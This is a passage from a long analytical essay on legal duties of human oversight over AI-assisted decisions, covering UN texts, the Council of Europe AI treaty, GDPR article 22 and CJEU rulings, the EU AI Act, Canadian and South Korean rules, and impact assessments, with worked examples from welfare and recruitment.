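China and India dissociated themselves from the Council's 2023 resolution but did not demand a vote. Manila Bulletin's *UN rights council calls for AI transparency* reported that China's representative objected to "controversial content" in the text. China has since put more emphasis on access and development. On 5 October 2026, one day before resolution 63/15, the Council adopted a Chinese proposal on accessibility. Xinhua's *Human Rights Council adopts China-proposed resolution on accessibility for all* (2026) lists the resolution's priorities for new technologies as innovation, inclusiveness, openness, fairness, safety and security. The list does not include human oversight, but a resolution on accessibility is only weak evidence of China's views on oversight.

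Many developing countries worry mainly that a few foreign firms will control the technology. *UN Human Rights Council once again navigates troubled waters* (Velez, 2026), a statement by the International Commission of Jurists, welcomes the insistence in resolution 63/15 that technical capacity should not be concentrated in a few hands. Khalilur Rahman, the President of the General Assembly, likewise said that AI governance must attend to the needs of developing countries and prevent a new divide. By his count, 128 delegations raised AI in the Assembly's general debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022 (Xinhua, *UN General Assembly concludes general debate*, 2026).

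This concern affects oversight in practice. A ministry that rents a foreign system and has no engineers of its own can appoint an overseer, but the overseer may be unable to find out why the system produced an output, and the ministry may be unable to have it changed. Training and access to open models, which the Council also calls for, would give such overseers more of the knowledge and power that Sterz and colleagues require.

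The disagreement about the forum became public in late November 2026, when a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* describes the draft as affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI for development. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies. The European Union objected that it tried to influence a separate UN process before substantive talks there had begun, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand called their own objections mainly procedural. Zambia abstained because poorer countries have no secured funding to take part properly in the second Global Dialogue. None of these objections concerned oversight, but if UN members cannot agree on where to negotiate, they will find it hard to agree on detailed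 rules such as who must check a benefit decision.

Companies take part in these discussions but are not bound by the results. Eight of them, including Microsoft, Mastercard and Lenovo, signed an agreement with UNESCO in February 2024 to apply its Recommendation when they design and use AI. In 2026 Microsoft published a code of conduct intended to keep its AI under human control. A company that writes its own rules also decides what counts as control and whether it has complied, which is a good reason for the independent verification that Türk wants.

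Campaigners mostly accept that these texts are useful but press for firmer wording. ARTICLE 19's *UN: AI resolution must prioritise human rights and sustainable development*, a joint response to resolution 78/265, called the resolution's measures "a useful menu of options" for states and companies. The phrase was meant as praise, but it also describes the resolution's weakness, since governments can decline to adopt any of the measures.

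### Who must oversee what, and what soft law can change

The texts answer this question to very different degrees.

| Text | Words on oversight | Who should act | What they should oversee |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2024 version) | "capacity for human agency and oversight" | Those who build, deploy or operate a system | Any AI system, as the context requires |
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | "final human determination" | Mainly member states | Life-and-death decisions and those that are hard to reverse |
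| Resolution 78/265 (2024) | "review of automated decisions", as one option | Member states | Non-military systems that make or support decisions about users |
| Global Digital Compact (2024) | "robust human oversight" | Governments | AI systems in general |
| Resolution 79/325 (2025) | A topic for discussion | Nobody in particular | Nothing in particular |
| Resolution 63/15 (2026) | "meaningful human oversight" | States and businesses, in general terms | AI in general |
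| Human rights office report (2026) | Human review and a right to contest | States, with independent bodies | AI-assisted decisions, with stricter limits in listed fields |

UNESCO is clearest about which decisions need a person, and the human rights office about which institutions should supervise. None of the texts specifies how much time an overseer needs or how many errors they should catch. The Nevada referee's five-minute check of an AI-drafted ruling could therefore be called "meaningful" oversight or a failure of it, and the texts give nobody the authority to decide which.

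Soft law can still have legal effects when binding laws draw on it. The OECD's definition of an AI system is the best example. Lawmakers in the European Union and negotiators at the Council of Europe both adopted close versions of it, so a non-binding text now helps determine which systems fall under binding law. The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights similarly influenced national laws that require companies to carry out due diligence. However, governments can adopt a definition more easily than a duty, because a definition alone imposes no obligations.

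UN member states can also put pressure on each other through the Universal Periodic Review, in which they examine each other's human rights records in turn. They could ask a government how it oversees the AI in its welfare offices. But ISHR reports persistent non-cooperation by the United States, home to many of the largest AI companies, and by Nicaragua. The UN's financial crisis will also leave fewer people to notice when a state ignores what it endorsed. It has cut the reporting and resources of the independent experts the Council appoints, affecting about one in four of those who work on particular themes.

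The texts may matter most in domestic courts, where lawyers can use them to interpret treaties that already bind the state. A lawyer for Bee could argue that India's duty to provide an effective remedy includes human review of AI-assisted decisions, citing the human rights office's report, which lists welfare administration as a high-risk field. An Indian court could reject this argument. India could also point out that it dissociated itself from the Council's 2023 resolution, but it would still be bound by the Covenant it joined in 1979.

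## The Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights

The UN texts give a lawyer for someone like Bismillah Bee only recommendations to cite when interpreting older treaties. The Council of Europe, however, has written a treaty on AI itself. The Council is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union and best known for the ECHR and the court in Strasbourg that applies it. In May 2024 its member governments adopted the Framework Convention on AI, number 225 in the Council's treaty series, which aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

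The Council of Europe's member states negotiated the treaty with the EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Japan and Israel. India did not take part, and could become a party only by invitation, after the treaty has entered into force and with the consent of every existing party.

### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

A state that signs a treaty shows that it intends to join. Until the state ratifies and the treaty enters into force, general treaty law obliges it only to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose. The treaty that the Council of Europe (2024) adopted enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council member states, have ratified it.

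The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories after Albania signed on 15 June 2026. Only the EU has ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty, lists no other ratification and no date of entry into force. Its latest logged change, on 29 June 2026, was Albania's signature. The treaty is therefore not in force. Nobody had ratified it by November 2025, when some vendors' websites claim it took effect.

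The EU counts towards the five ratifications the treaty needs to enter into force, but not towards the three that must come from member states of the Council of Europe, because it is not a member. At least four more signatories must ratify. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, so those three ratifications will probably have to come from the 15 other Council members that have signed, such as Norway, Ukraine, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

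Ratification may take a while. The Swiss government decided in February 2025 to ratify the treaty, but it will consult on the necessary legislation only in spring 2027, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a page from OFCOM, the Swiss communications office. In June 2026, nearly two years after the United Kingdom signed, Lord Clement-Jones asked in the House of Lords when it would ratify (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*). At the signing ceremony in September 2024, the Council's Secretary General had hoped ratifications would follow quickly, Eunews reported.

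### From a state's promise to a person's claim

A state that joins the treaty promises to "adopt or maintain" measures that give effect to it. Because of the word "maintain", a government can conclude that its existing data protection and equality laws are enough. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) also accepts guidance, internal procedures and court rulings as possible measures. States should scale these measures to the severity and probability of harm.

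The drafters also state that they did not intend to create new human rights. The treaty therefore does not include Shany's proposed right to a human decision. Its purpose is to make states apply to AI the rights they already recognise.

The treaty affects individuals mainly through national law. The law firm Bär & Karrer explains in *No Swiss AI Act* that the treaty is not self-executing, so a person in Switzerland cannot bring a court claim based on the treaty alone. The government must first draft an act, which will cover transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. Once parliament has passed the act, someone harmed by an AI system could rely on it. Some other constitutions give treaties more direct effect, but promises to take "appropriate" measures are probably too vague for most judges to apply without legislation.

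Under article 33, a federal state may enter a reservation that limits its obligations to fit its constitution, as long as the treaty still applies to its central government. The treaty allows no other reservations. If the United States ratified on those terms, Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline could remain outside the treaty. The federal government would have to inform Pennsylvania of the relevant provisions and recommend them, but it could let the state decide whether to adopt them.

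### What "oversight" covers

Under article 8, each state must ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements tailored to the specific contexts and risks". The phrase "human oversight" does not appear in the treaty. A December 2023 draft still included "human agency and oversight" in one option for the preamble (Council of Europe, 2023), but the negotiators did not keep it.

The drafters use "oversight" very broadly in the explanatory report, which is not an authoritative interpretation. They include laws, codes of practice, audits, certification, technical standards, impact assessments, public consultations and education programmes, as well as regulators and human rights bodies. Most of these are forms of institutional oversight, but the drafters also encourage states to ensure effective oversight mechanisms, "including human oversight". A state could arguably satisfy article 8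 with good auditors and an active regulator, without appointing an overseer for each system, but this would do little to help a family get one wrong decision corrected.

Article 15 is more useful to that family. It requires that people have effective procedural guarantees, under the law that already applies, when an AI system significantly affects their human rights. The drafters give human oversight as an example of such a guarantee, and accept review by a person before or after the decision. Where appropriate, the system should have built-in limits that it cannot override and should respond to its operator. The overseer should have "the necessary competence, training and authority".

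These conditions cover much of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access. They do not mention time, attention or motive, so the Nevada referee's five-minute check could satisfy them.

Article 7 supports these safeguards with a broader commitment by states to respect human dignity and individual autonomy. The drafters warn against reducing people to "mere data points". This is close to the argument that dignity requires a human decision, but the drafters do not conclude that a human must decide.

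Article 9 commits states to ensuring accountability for harm. The drafters want to make it possible to trace decisions to specific people or organisations, which would help a victim when several firms contributed to one system. But tracing could also create what Elish calls a moral crumple zone if the easiest person to trace is the official who clicked "approve". The drafters partly guard against this by asking states to recognise the different roles of everyone involved.

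### What the treaty could have changed in the Dutch benefits scandal

If the treaty had bound the Netherlands in 2013, when the tax administration began scoring applications for childcare benefit, Article 16 would have required measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks to human rights, and to document and monitor them throughout the system's life. Where appropriate, officials would have had to test the system before first use and consider the views of people it might affect. The Council has since developed HUDERIA, a voluntary method for such assessments.

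An assessment might have exposed the use of nationality years before the data protection authority declared it unlawful, because someone would have had to justify each of the model's inputs. But article 16 provides for testing only AI systems, not the people who oversee them, so the tax administration would not have had to prove that officials could spot a wrong score without knowing the reasons for it. Green proposes requiring such proof.

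The parents also did not know why officials suspected them. Article 14 requires states to ensure that people have enough information to contest decisions "made or substantially informed" by an AI system and, where appropriate, the use of the system itself. People must also have an effective way to complain to a competent authority. Article 14 therefore covers more decisions than the laws Green criticised for applying only to fully automated ones.

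However, each state decides what "substantially informed" means. The Dutch government could have argued that the score only selected a file and that an official then decided to suspend payment. The drafters also allow states to balance transparency against trade secrets, which were Telangana's reason for withholding its supplier's source code. Article 14 requires states to provide remedies only to the extent that their other international obligations already do.

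Article 26 requires each country to have an independent and impartial body with enough powers, expertise and resources to supervise compliance. A state can give this task to an existing regulator. The drafters also allow the body to be part of a government department if it is functionally independent, so its independence depends largely on who appoints its staff and controls its budget.

None of these articles would have changed the all-or-nothing repayment rule, which would have ruined some families even if officials had applied it without error.

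A government that finds a use of AI incompatible with human rights must consider a ban, a moratorium or another measure. Each government makes this judgement for itself, so the treaty does not contain the common red lines that Türk wants. In March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors the EU's institutions, criticised the lack of clear prohibitions, according to *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), a page by the campaign group Center for AI and Digital Policy.

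### How states may treat private companies

A company that acts for a public authority has the same obligations as the authority. If India joined, Telangana could not avoid the treaty's obligations by having Posidex run its welfare software. Under article 3, a state can either apply the treaty's main obligations to other private companies, such as a bank that uses AI to assess borrowers, or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks, which can be voluntary measures. The state must declare which it will do.

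Norway has declared that it will apply the main obligations to private companies, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU will apply them through its AI Act and other EU law. Someone refused a loan in Norway should therefore eventually have the safeguards in articles 14 and 15 against the bank. In Ukraine, the borrower's protection will depend on which measures the government considers appropriate, and these could be a strict law or a code of conduct.

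In the announcement that CAIDP reproduces, the Council says the choice is necessary because legal systems differ around the world. The drafters expect states that choose other measures to develop their approach as they regulate the private sector. The choice probably made the treaty easier for countries such as the United States to sign. But the Council's Parliamentary Assembly had warned in 2020 that self-regulation and soft law had not protected human rights sufficiently, and the treaty lets states rely on much the same tools. States must declare their choice, so campaigners can at least see what each government has chosen.

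### National security and defence

A state does not have to apply the treaty to AI activities that protect its national security, whether a public agency or a contractor carries them out. Ordinary police work remains covered unless national security is at stake. If a government uses the same face recognition system to find spies and to process visas, the treaty still covers the visa work. The treaty excludes national defence altogether because, the drafters explain, the Council's founding statute puts defence outside the organisation's remit.

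In September 2023 civil society groups warned that a national security exemption could help authoritarian governments. They wanted the treaty either to omit national security or to treat it only as a possible reason for restricting rights, so that a government would have to show that each restriction had a clear legal basis and was necessary and proportionate.

The drafters answer that existing human rights treaties still apply to security work, including their tests of necessity and proportionality. This is true but only partly answers the objection. Someone whom an AI system wrongly placed on a security watchlist could still claim a violation of privacy, but could not rely on the AI treaty for the information needed to prove it or for a risk assessment of the system. Governments also have an incentive to describe borderline uses as national security, and the treaty gives no international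 body the power to overrule them.

Civil society had limited influence over this wording. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry took part in the negotiations as observers. But in January 2023 CAIDP, AlgorithmWatch, Global Partners Digital and Fair Trials protested that governments had excluded civil society organisations from the drafting group.

### No international complaint procedure

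Once the treaty is in force, its follow-up body will be the Conference of the Parties, made up of representatives of the governments that have joined. Each government must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can identify problems, hold public hearings and make non-binding recommendations on how to interpret the treaty. If two governments disagree about what the treaty means, they must settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means.

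Individuals cannot complain to the Conference. The drafters leave remedies to each country's courts and authorities, which fits their aim of applying existing rights without creating new ones. This is a weakness if a government interprets "substantially informed" narrowly and the courts accept its interpretation. The Conference could recommend a broader meaning, but could not reopen an individual's case.

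People in the Council's member states can still apply to the European Court of Human Rights after trying their national courts. They would have to claim a breach of the European Convention on Human Rights, but the AI treaty might help them argue it. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the treaty's principles can guide the interpretation of existing human rights standards. The Court has used other treaties this way. In *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008), a trade union case, it drew on provisions of the European Social Charter that Turkey had not accepted.

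A benefits claimant could similarly cite the conditions the drafters set for overseers to argue that review by an untrained official was not an effective remedy. The judges could reject this argument, especially while the treaty is not in force. People in Canada, Japan and the United States cannot bring a case against their own governments in that court.

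## Legal duties of human oversight in the European Union, Canada and South Korea

Two EU laws deal with human oversight directly, so people in the EU do not have to wait for the Council of Europe's treaty. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted fully automated decisions since 2018. The AI Act of 2024 requires companies to design oversight into high-risk AI systems and assign competent people to carry it out, but lawmakers have postponed these duties.

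### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people the right not to have software alone make a decision about them if the decision has a legal effect, such as the refusal of a social benefit, or a similarly significant effect on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention as examples. Showing someone an advertisement for shoes would normally not have a significant enough effect to be covered.

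An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

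Article 22 therefore normally requires a human in the loop, but allows human review afterwards where an exception applies. The article remains in force in the EU, though the European Commission has proposed changing it. The United Kingdom has replaced its version, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*.

European data protection authorities do not accept that a company can avoid the rule by having an employee press a button. They expect the employee to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. If the employee routinely applies the software's output without influencing the result, the authorities still regard the decision as solely automated. This is hard for a refused applicant to prove, since the applicant rarely knows what the employee did.

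### When a score is already the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts, considered a related way of avoiding article 22 in a case about credit scores. A woman known in the proceedings as OQ was refused a loan after the lender received a negative assessment from SCHUFA, a German company that predicts whether consumers will repay their debts. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

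If the court had accepted that argument, OQ could not have obtained a proper explanation from anyone. The lender that made the decision would generally not know how the score worked, and SCHUFA, which did know, would not have counted as the decision-maker.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU closed this gap by treating the calculation of the score as a decision in itself, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Article 22 may therefore still apply when an employee merely adopts such a score, because the automated decision was made before the employee signed. This partly answers Green's objection that a rubber stamp is enough to escape laws on fully automated decisions.

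The CJEU also interpreted article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody complains. National legislation may authorise automated scoring, but it must at least allow people to obtain human intervention and challenge the result.

The ruling leaves open how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the score to count as decisive. If bank staff refused 70 per cent of applicants with low scores, a court would have to decide whether that was enough. It would also have to decide whether staff had relied on the scores or had reached the same conclusions independently, as careful employees might if the scores were accurate. The ruling offers less protection when a score only starts an investigation, as in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, because an official's findings come between the score and the refusal.

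### The right to an explanation

People can hardly contest a decision if they don't know the reasons for it. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit insufficient. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people subject to a solely automated decision have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach it. They must be able to understand which of their data the software used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because most people could not use either to challenge the result. The court suggested that a company might instead explain how much different data would have changed the outcome. It would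 have been enough to tell Bismillah Bee that the family would have passed the vehicle check without the car.

A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. Under this approach, Telangana could not have settled the matter just by citing its supplier's rights over the code, though Bee might still not have been entitled to see the code herself.

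### What providers must build in

The GDPR protects people facing particular decisions, whereas article 14 of the AI Act starts with the design of the product. The current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight should prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It must also suit the system's risks, autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

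The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a provider of recruitment software might include a screen where recruiters enter their own assessment before seeing the software's score, and might instruct the deployer to check rejected applications every week.

Article 14(4) lists what the system must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

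- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it, so that they can detect and deal with malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly, using the tools available;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

The powers to override and stop the system correspond to what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, and the abilities to understand and interpret it correspond to epistemic access. Awareness of automation bias is the weakest item, because people can know about a bias and still have it. The list also omits time and motive. A recruiter whose bonus depends on filling posts quickly could have all the listed abilities and rarely use them.

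Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a human in the loop, and argue that article 14 of the AI Act requires something closer to a well-prepared human on the loop. A company can therefore comply with one law and breach the other. For example, a supervisor who monitors automatic rejections and can halt them may provide the oversight that article 14 requires, but each rejection is still a solely automated decision under article 22.

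### Two people for remote biometric identification

Article 14(5) sets an extra condition for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

If two reviewers would each wrongly confirm 30 per cent of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 9 per cent. Requiring both to confirm a match also means missing more true matches. If each recognises 90 per cent of true matches, both will confirm only 81 per cent. The benefit shrinks if both reviewers examine the same blurred image, or if each trusts the other to do the work, a risk that Gaube and colleagues found in hiring.

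EU or national legislators can exempt police, migration, border and asylum uses from the two-person rule if they consider it disproportionate, even where a false match could lead to an arrest or deportation. Other rules in the Act partly compensate for this. Police who use such a system to search recorded material for a suspect generally need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours. They also may not take a decision that harms someone legally on the basis of the match alone.

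### What deployers must do

Even a well-designed AI system needs suitable people to oversee it. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The most important is to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". "Support" could reasonably include enough time, although the AI Act doesn't specify this.

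Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk to people's rights even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. When a system in one of the Act's listed uses makes or assists decisions about people, the deployer must tell those people that it is using the system. An employer must therefore tell job applicants that it uses such a system even if a recruiter makes the final decision.

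For listed uses such as recruitment, these duties apply from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. Until then, a rejected job applicant has to rely on the GDPR and other existing laws, such as anti-discrimination law.

### One recruitment system under both laws

In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff at an Italian bank to examine how recruitment software built on another company's language model could comply with the AI Act. The software extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into numbers for comparison, scores each applicant's fit and produces a ranked shortlist. A recruiter then makes the final decision.

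Suppose that a bank receives 2,000 applications for 20 jobs. It buys an AI system from a software company to rank the applications, and its recruiters read only the top 100. The software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The bank is also the controller under the GDPR, meaning that it decides why and how to use the applicants' data.

The European Commission's *Employment*, a web page of examples, lists job matching and ranking tools as high-risk. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats parts that together influence a decision as one system, though a provider might argue that the part that reads CVs only does clerical work. This treatment is sensible because if the software fails to recognise a foreign degree when it reads a CV, the applicant's score may fall and the recruiter may never learn why.

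| Stage | Software company | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Design the oversight tools, explain the system's limits and specify any checks the bank must do | Choose and train overseers, give them authority, and tell applicants about the system |
| Ranking | Let recruiters interpret scores and override them | Compare scores with CVs and watch for unusual patterns |
| Rejection | Let recruiters reopen and reverse a result | Have a person decide, or rely on an exception in article 22 |
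| Complaint | Supply the bank with the information it needs | Explain a solely automated rejection and have a person reconsider it |

A recruiter chooses whom to hire from the 100 people on the bank's shortlist, but nobody considers the other 1,900 applicants, so their rejections are probably solely automated decisions under article 22. The SCHUFA ruling involved a separate scoring company, so it is less certain to apply to a bank that uses the software itself. But the bank would have difficulty showing that a person decided to reject an application if nobody had read it.

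The bank could argue that it receives so many applications that automation is necessary for entering into employment contracts, but this is debatable because it could hire more recruiters or use simpler criteria. Consent is also a doubtful basis, because someone who needs a job may not feel free to refuse. Even if an exception applied, rejected applicants would be entitled to human intervention, and running the same software again would not meet that requirement.

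Having a recruiter approve all the rejections in one eight-hour day would not solve the problem, because it would leave about 15 seconds per applicant, too little time to read a CV and question the score. The check would probably fail under article 22 because the recruiter would have no real influence on the decision. It would also be poor evidence that the bank had given the recruiter the support that article 26 requires.

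It would be better for recruiters to assess a random sample of applications without seeing the scores. If 5 per cent of the 1,900 rejected applicants should have reached the shortlist, a sample of 100 of them would contain about five such applicants. The bank could then have the system corrected and reopen the affected applications. This would improve oversight under the AI Act, but the bank would still need a human decision or a valid exception for each rejection under the GDPR.

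### "Effective" without a measured threshold

Article 14 requires effective oversight but does not specify how many errors an overseer should catch. Bauer (2026) argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that regulators cannot easily verify the ability to override a system, so they look at procedure instead, such as whether the company appointed and trained someone. In practice, companies may have even less evidence than this. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough.

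*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) criticises the Act's lack of quantified fairness measures. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A tool that shortlists 80 per cent of the qualified people in each group, and nobody else, selects 40 men and 24 women. It treats qualified applicants equally but selects the two groups at different rates. An overseer cannot tell whether to correct this without knowing which fairness measure applies.

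No single threshold would suit recruitment, medical scans and border checks, which is the usual defence of the Act's general wording. But that wording lets a company call weak oversight proportionate. A separate threshold for each use would be more practical. It would have to be based on both the errors that overseers correct and those they introduce.

Technical standards could supply such thresholds. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The standards for high-risk AI are late. In the meantime, the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, gives companies guidance on article 14.

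Standards will help only if they require evidence of performance, such as tests with planted errors. A standard that required only a training certificate and a named overseer would repeat the problem Bauer describes. Legitimacy is also a concern, because choosing between fairness measures is partly a political decision, and technical committees are a poor place to make it. Teodorescu and colleagues propose combining industry standards with legislation and having companies publish yearly self-assessments that an outside body could audit. The outside audit matters most, since a company assessing its own overseers has little reason to look for failures.

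Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, suggests a different solution, in which a provider would promise by contract to pay if its human fallback failed. A large enough promise would show that the provider trusted its own arrangements. This might reassure a bank buying recruitment software, but it would do less for a rejected applicant, who is not a party to the contract and may never discover the mistake.

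### Who carries the burden

Because article 14 lets providers rely on safeguards that deployers carry out, a company could build few safeguards into its hiring software and simply instruct a bank's recruiters to "review all rankings critically". The bank would have to make up for the poor design with training and staff time. Dividing the work makes sense because the bank knows its jobs and recruiters better than the software company does. But the provider remains responsible for a system that people can effectively oversee, so an instruction alone should not be enough if the screen hides the rejected applications.

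Punzi and colleagues point out that a software company that builds a recruitment system on another firm's language model is legally responsible for the system, but may not get the technical details it needs to show compliance. A bank using the system then receives incomplete information and may struggle to oversee it properly. Contracts and standards could require better documentation, but a small software company may have little power to demand it from a large AI developer.

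### Systems outside the high-risk rules

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses is exhaustive, and whether a system falls within it depends on the purpose its provider intends. If an employer ranks applicants with a general chatbot whose maker did not intend it for hiring, the maker has not necessarily supplied a high-risk system. The Act partly addresses this by treating a company that repurposes a system for a high-risk use as its provider, but the employer may be unable to redesign the chatbot.

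The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out exemptions for systems on the list that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment. A provider decides for itself whether an exemption applies, though it must document its reasoning and register the system. A system cannot be exempt if it profiles people, which means automatically evaluating their personal characteristics. Tools that score job applicants usually do this.

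The Commission's draft guidelines would prevent some abuse of these exemptions. A provider could not escape the high-risk rules simply by requiring human approval, because adding a person does not change a system's intended purpose. Human involvement would matter only as evidence that the system performs a narrow or preparatory task, or improves work that a person has already completed. *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), from the legal blog Data Protection Report, also concludes that the exemptions should be interpreted narrowly. But *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), from the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, cautions that the guidelines will not be binding even in their final form, and that only the CJEU can settle the Act's meaning.

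Some gaps would remain even under the guidelines. For instance, when the owner of an incorporated company backs a loan to it, the European Commission would not count the lender's assessment of the owner as high-risk credit scoring, because the company is the main beneficiary. The owner could still invoke article 22 of the GDPR if software alone made a decision with significant effects on them personally. The list of high-risk uses is kept narrow to spare less risky systems the cost of compliance. This is fair if the list captures the most harmful uses, but people in an omitted category lose the protection however serious their own case is.

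### Canada and South Korea

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a 2019 policy for federal government departments, ties human involvement more explicitly to how much is at stake. It covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. A department's impact assessment places each system at one of four levels, according to how serious and lasting its effects could be. Software may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but at the two higher levels people must take part during the process and a person must make the final decision. This gives officials a clearer instruction than article 14's call for proportionate oversight, but human approval can be a formality under either set of rules. Departments also assess their own systems, and the directive does not cover private employers such as the bank in the recruitment example.

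South Korea's AI Basic Act, also translated as the AI Framework Act, is closer to the EU's approach and covers private businesses. "High-impact" AI includes systems that may significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in areas such as health care, recruitment, loan assessment and public services. Businesses that provide such systems must arrange for human management and supervision, manage risks, protect users and explain results as far as technically feasible. The Act describes what the overseer must be able to do in less detail than article 14, and leaves more to decrees and guidelines. Its duties fall on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services that use it, so an employer that only buys a recruitment tool for its own use may not have a duty equivalent to the one in article 26. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (roughly 20,000 US dollars),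 which a large company could treat as a minor expense.

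## Impact assessments, regulators and courts

Suppose that software checks benefit applications from 9,000 people in a country's majority population and 1,000 in a minority. It wrongly flags 180 of the majority applicants (2 per cent) and 40 of the minority applicants (4 per cent) as fraudulent. An overseer who reviews the flagged files and catches every mistake will find that more than four in five of the wrongly flagged people belong to the majority. The overseer could reasonably conclude that the software treats the minority no worse, although a minority applicant is twice as likely to be wrongly flagged. To discover this, someone has to know how many people in each group applied, including the thousands whose files never reach the overseer.

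A regulator or an auditor can collect those figures. Institutions can also ask questions that would not come up in reviewing a single file, such as whether the agency had the legal power to combine its databases, or whether anyone tested the software before buying it. This is the main advantage of the shift to institutional oversight that Green recommends.

### What an impact assessment involves

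An impact assessment is supposed to raise such questions before a system causes harm. Telangana could have carried one out before it used Samagra Vedika to judge applications for food cards.

Officials would have started by describing the whole procedure in which the software was used, not only the software. If they had written only "a tool to assist officers", they would have left out that an officer needed reasons and evidence to disagree with the tool.

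Next they would have listed the people and rights at risk. The people include the applicants, children in their households and people with common names, and the rights include social security, privacy, equal treatment and an effective remedy. *No Walkovers*, a 2026 article from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL), reports professional advice to break the data down finely, for instance by gender, ethnicity and age.

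Checking one characteristic at a time can miss disadvantage that arises from a combination of them. Suppose there are four groups of equal size, and the software wrongly refuses 6 per cent of majority men, 2 per cent of majority women, 2 per cent of minority men and 6 per cent of minority women. The average is 4 per cent for men, for women, for the majority and for the minority, so separate checks on sex and ethnicity show no difference. Yet minority women are wrongly refused three times as often as majority women. Lawyers call this kind of disadvantage intersectional, and *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) makes it central to its analysis of the EU's version of the procedure.

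The officials would then have rated how severe each harm would be and how likely. Severity depends on how badly the harm affects each person, how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo it. Many organisations multiply a severity score by a likelihood score, which can mislead. On two five-point scales, a rare disaster (5 × 1) scores the same as a near-certain nuisance (1 × 5), so families going hungry could rank equally with letters arriving late. The UN's Guiding Principles instead tell companies to begin with the most severe harms if they cannot deal with every harm at once.

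Consultation can correct officials' assumptions. Residents of Hyderabad, for example, could have told them that many men have names like Syed Ali. BIICL warns against using AI to summarise what people say in consultations, because the AI may leave out a small group's concerns as statistically insignificant.

After identifying the risks, the officials could have required a home visit before refusing a household because of a car, let the household keep buying cheap rice until the visit, and set a rate of false matches at which the office would switch the software off. A human overseer is another possible safeguard, and the assessment should explain how the agency will check whether the overseer catches errors.

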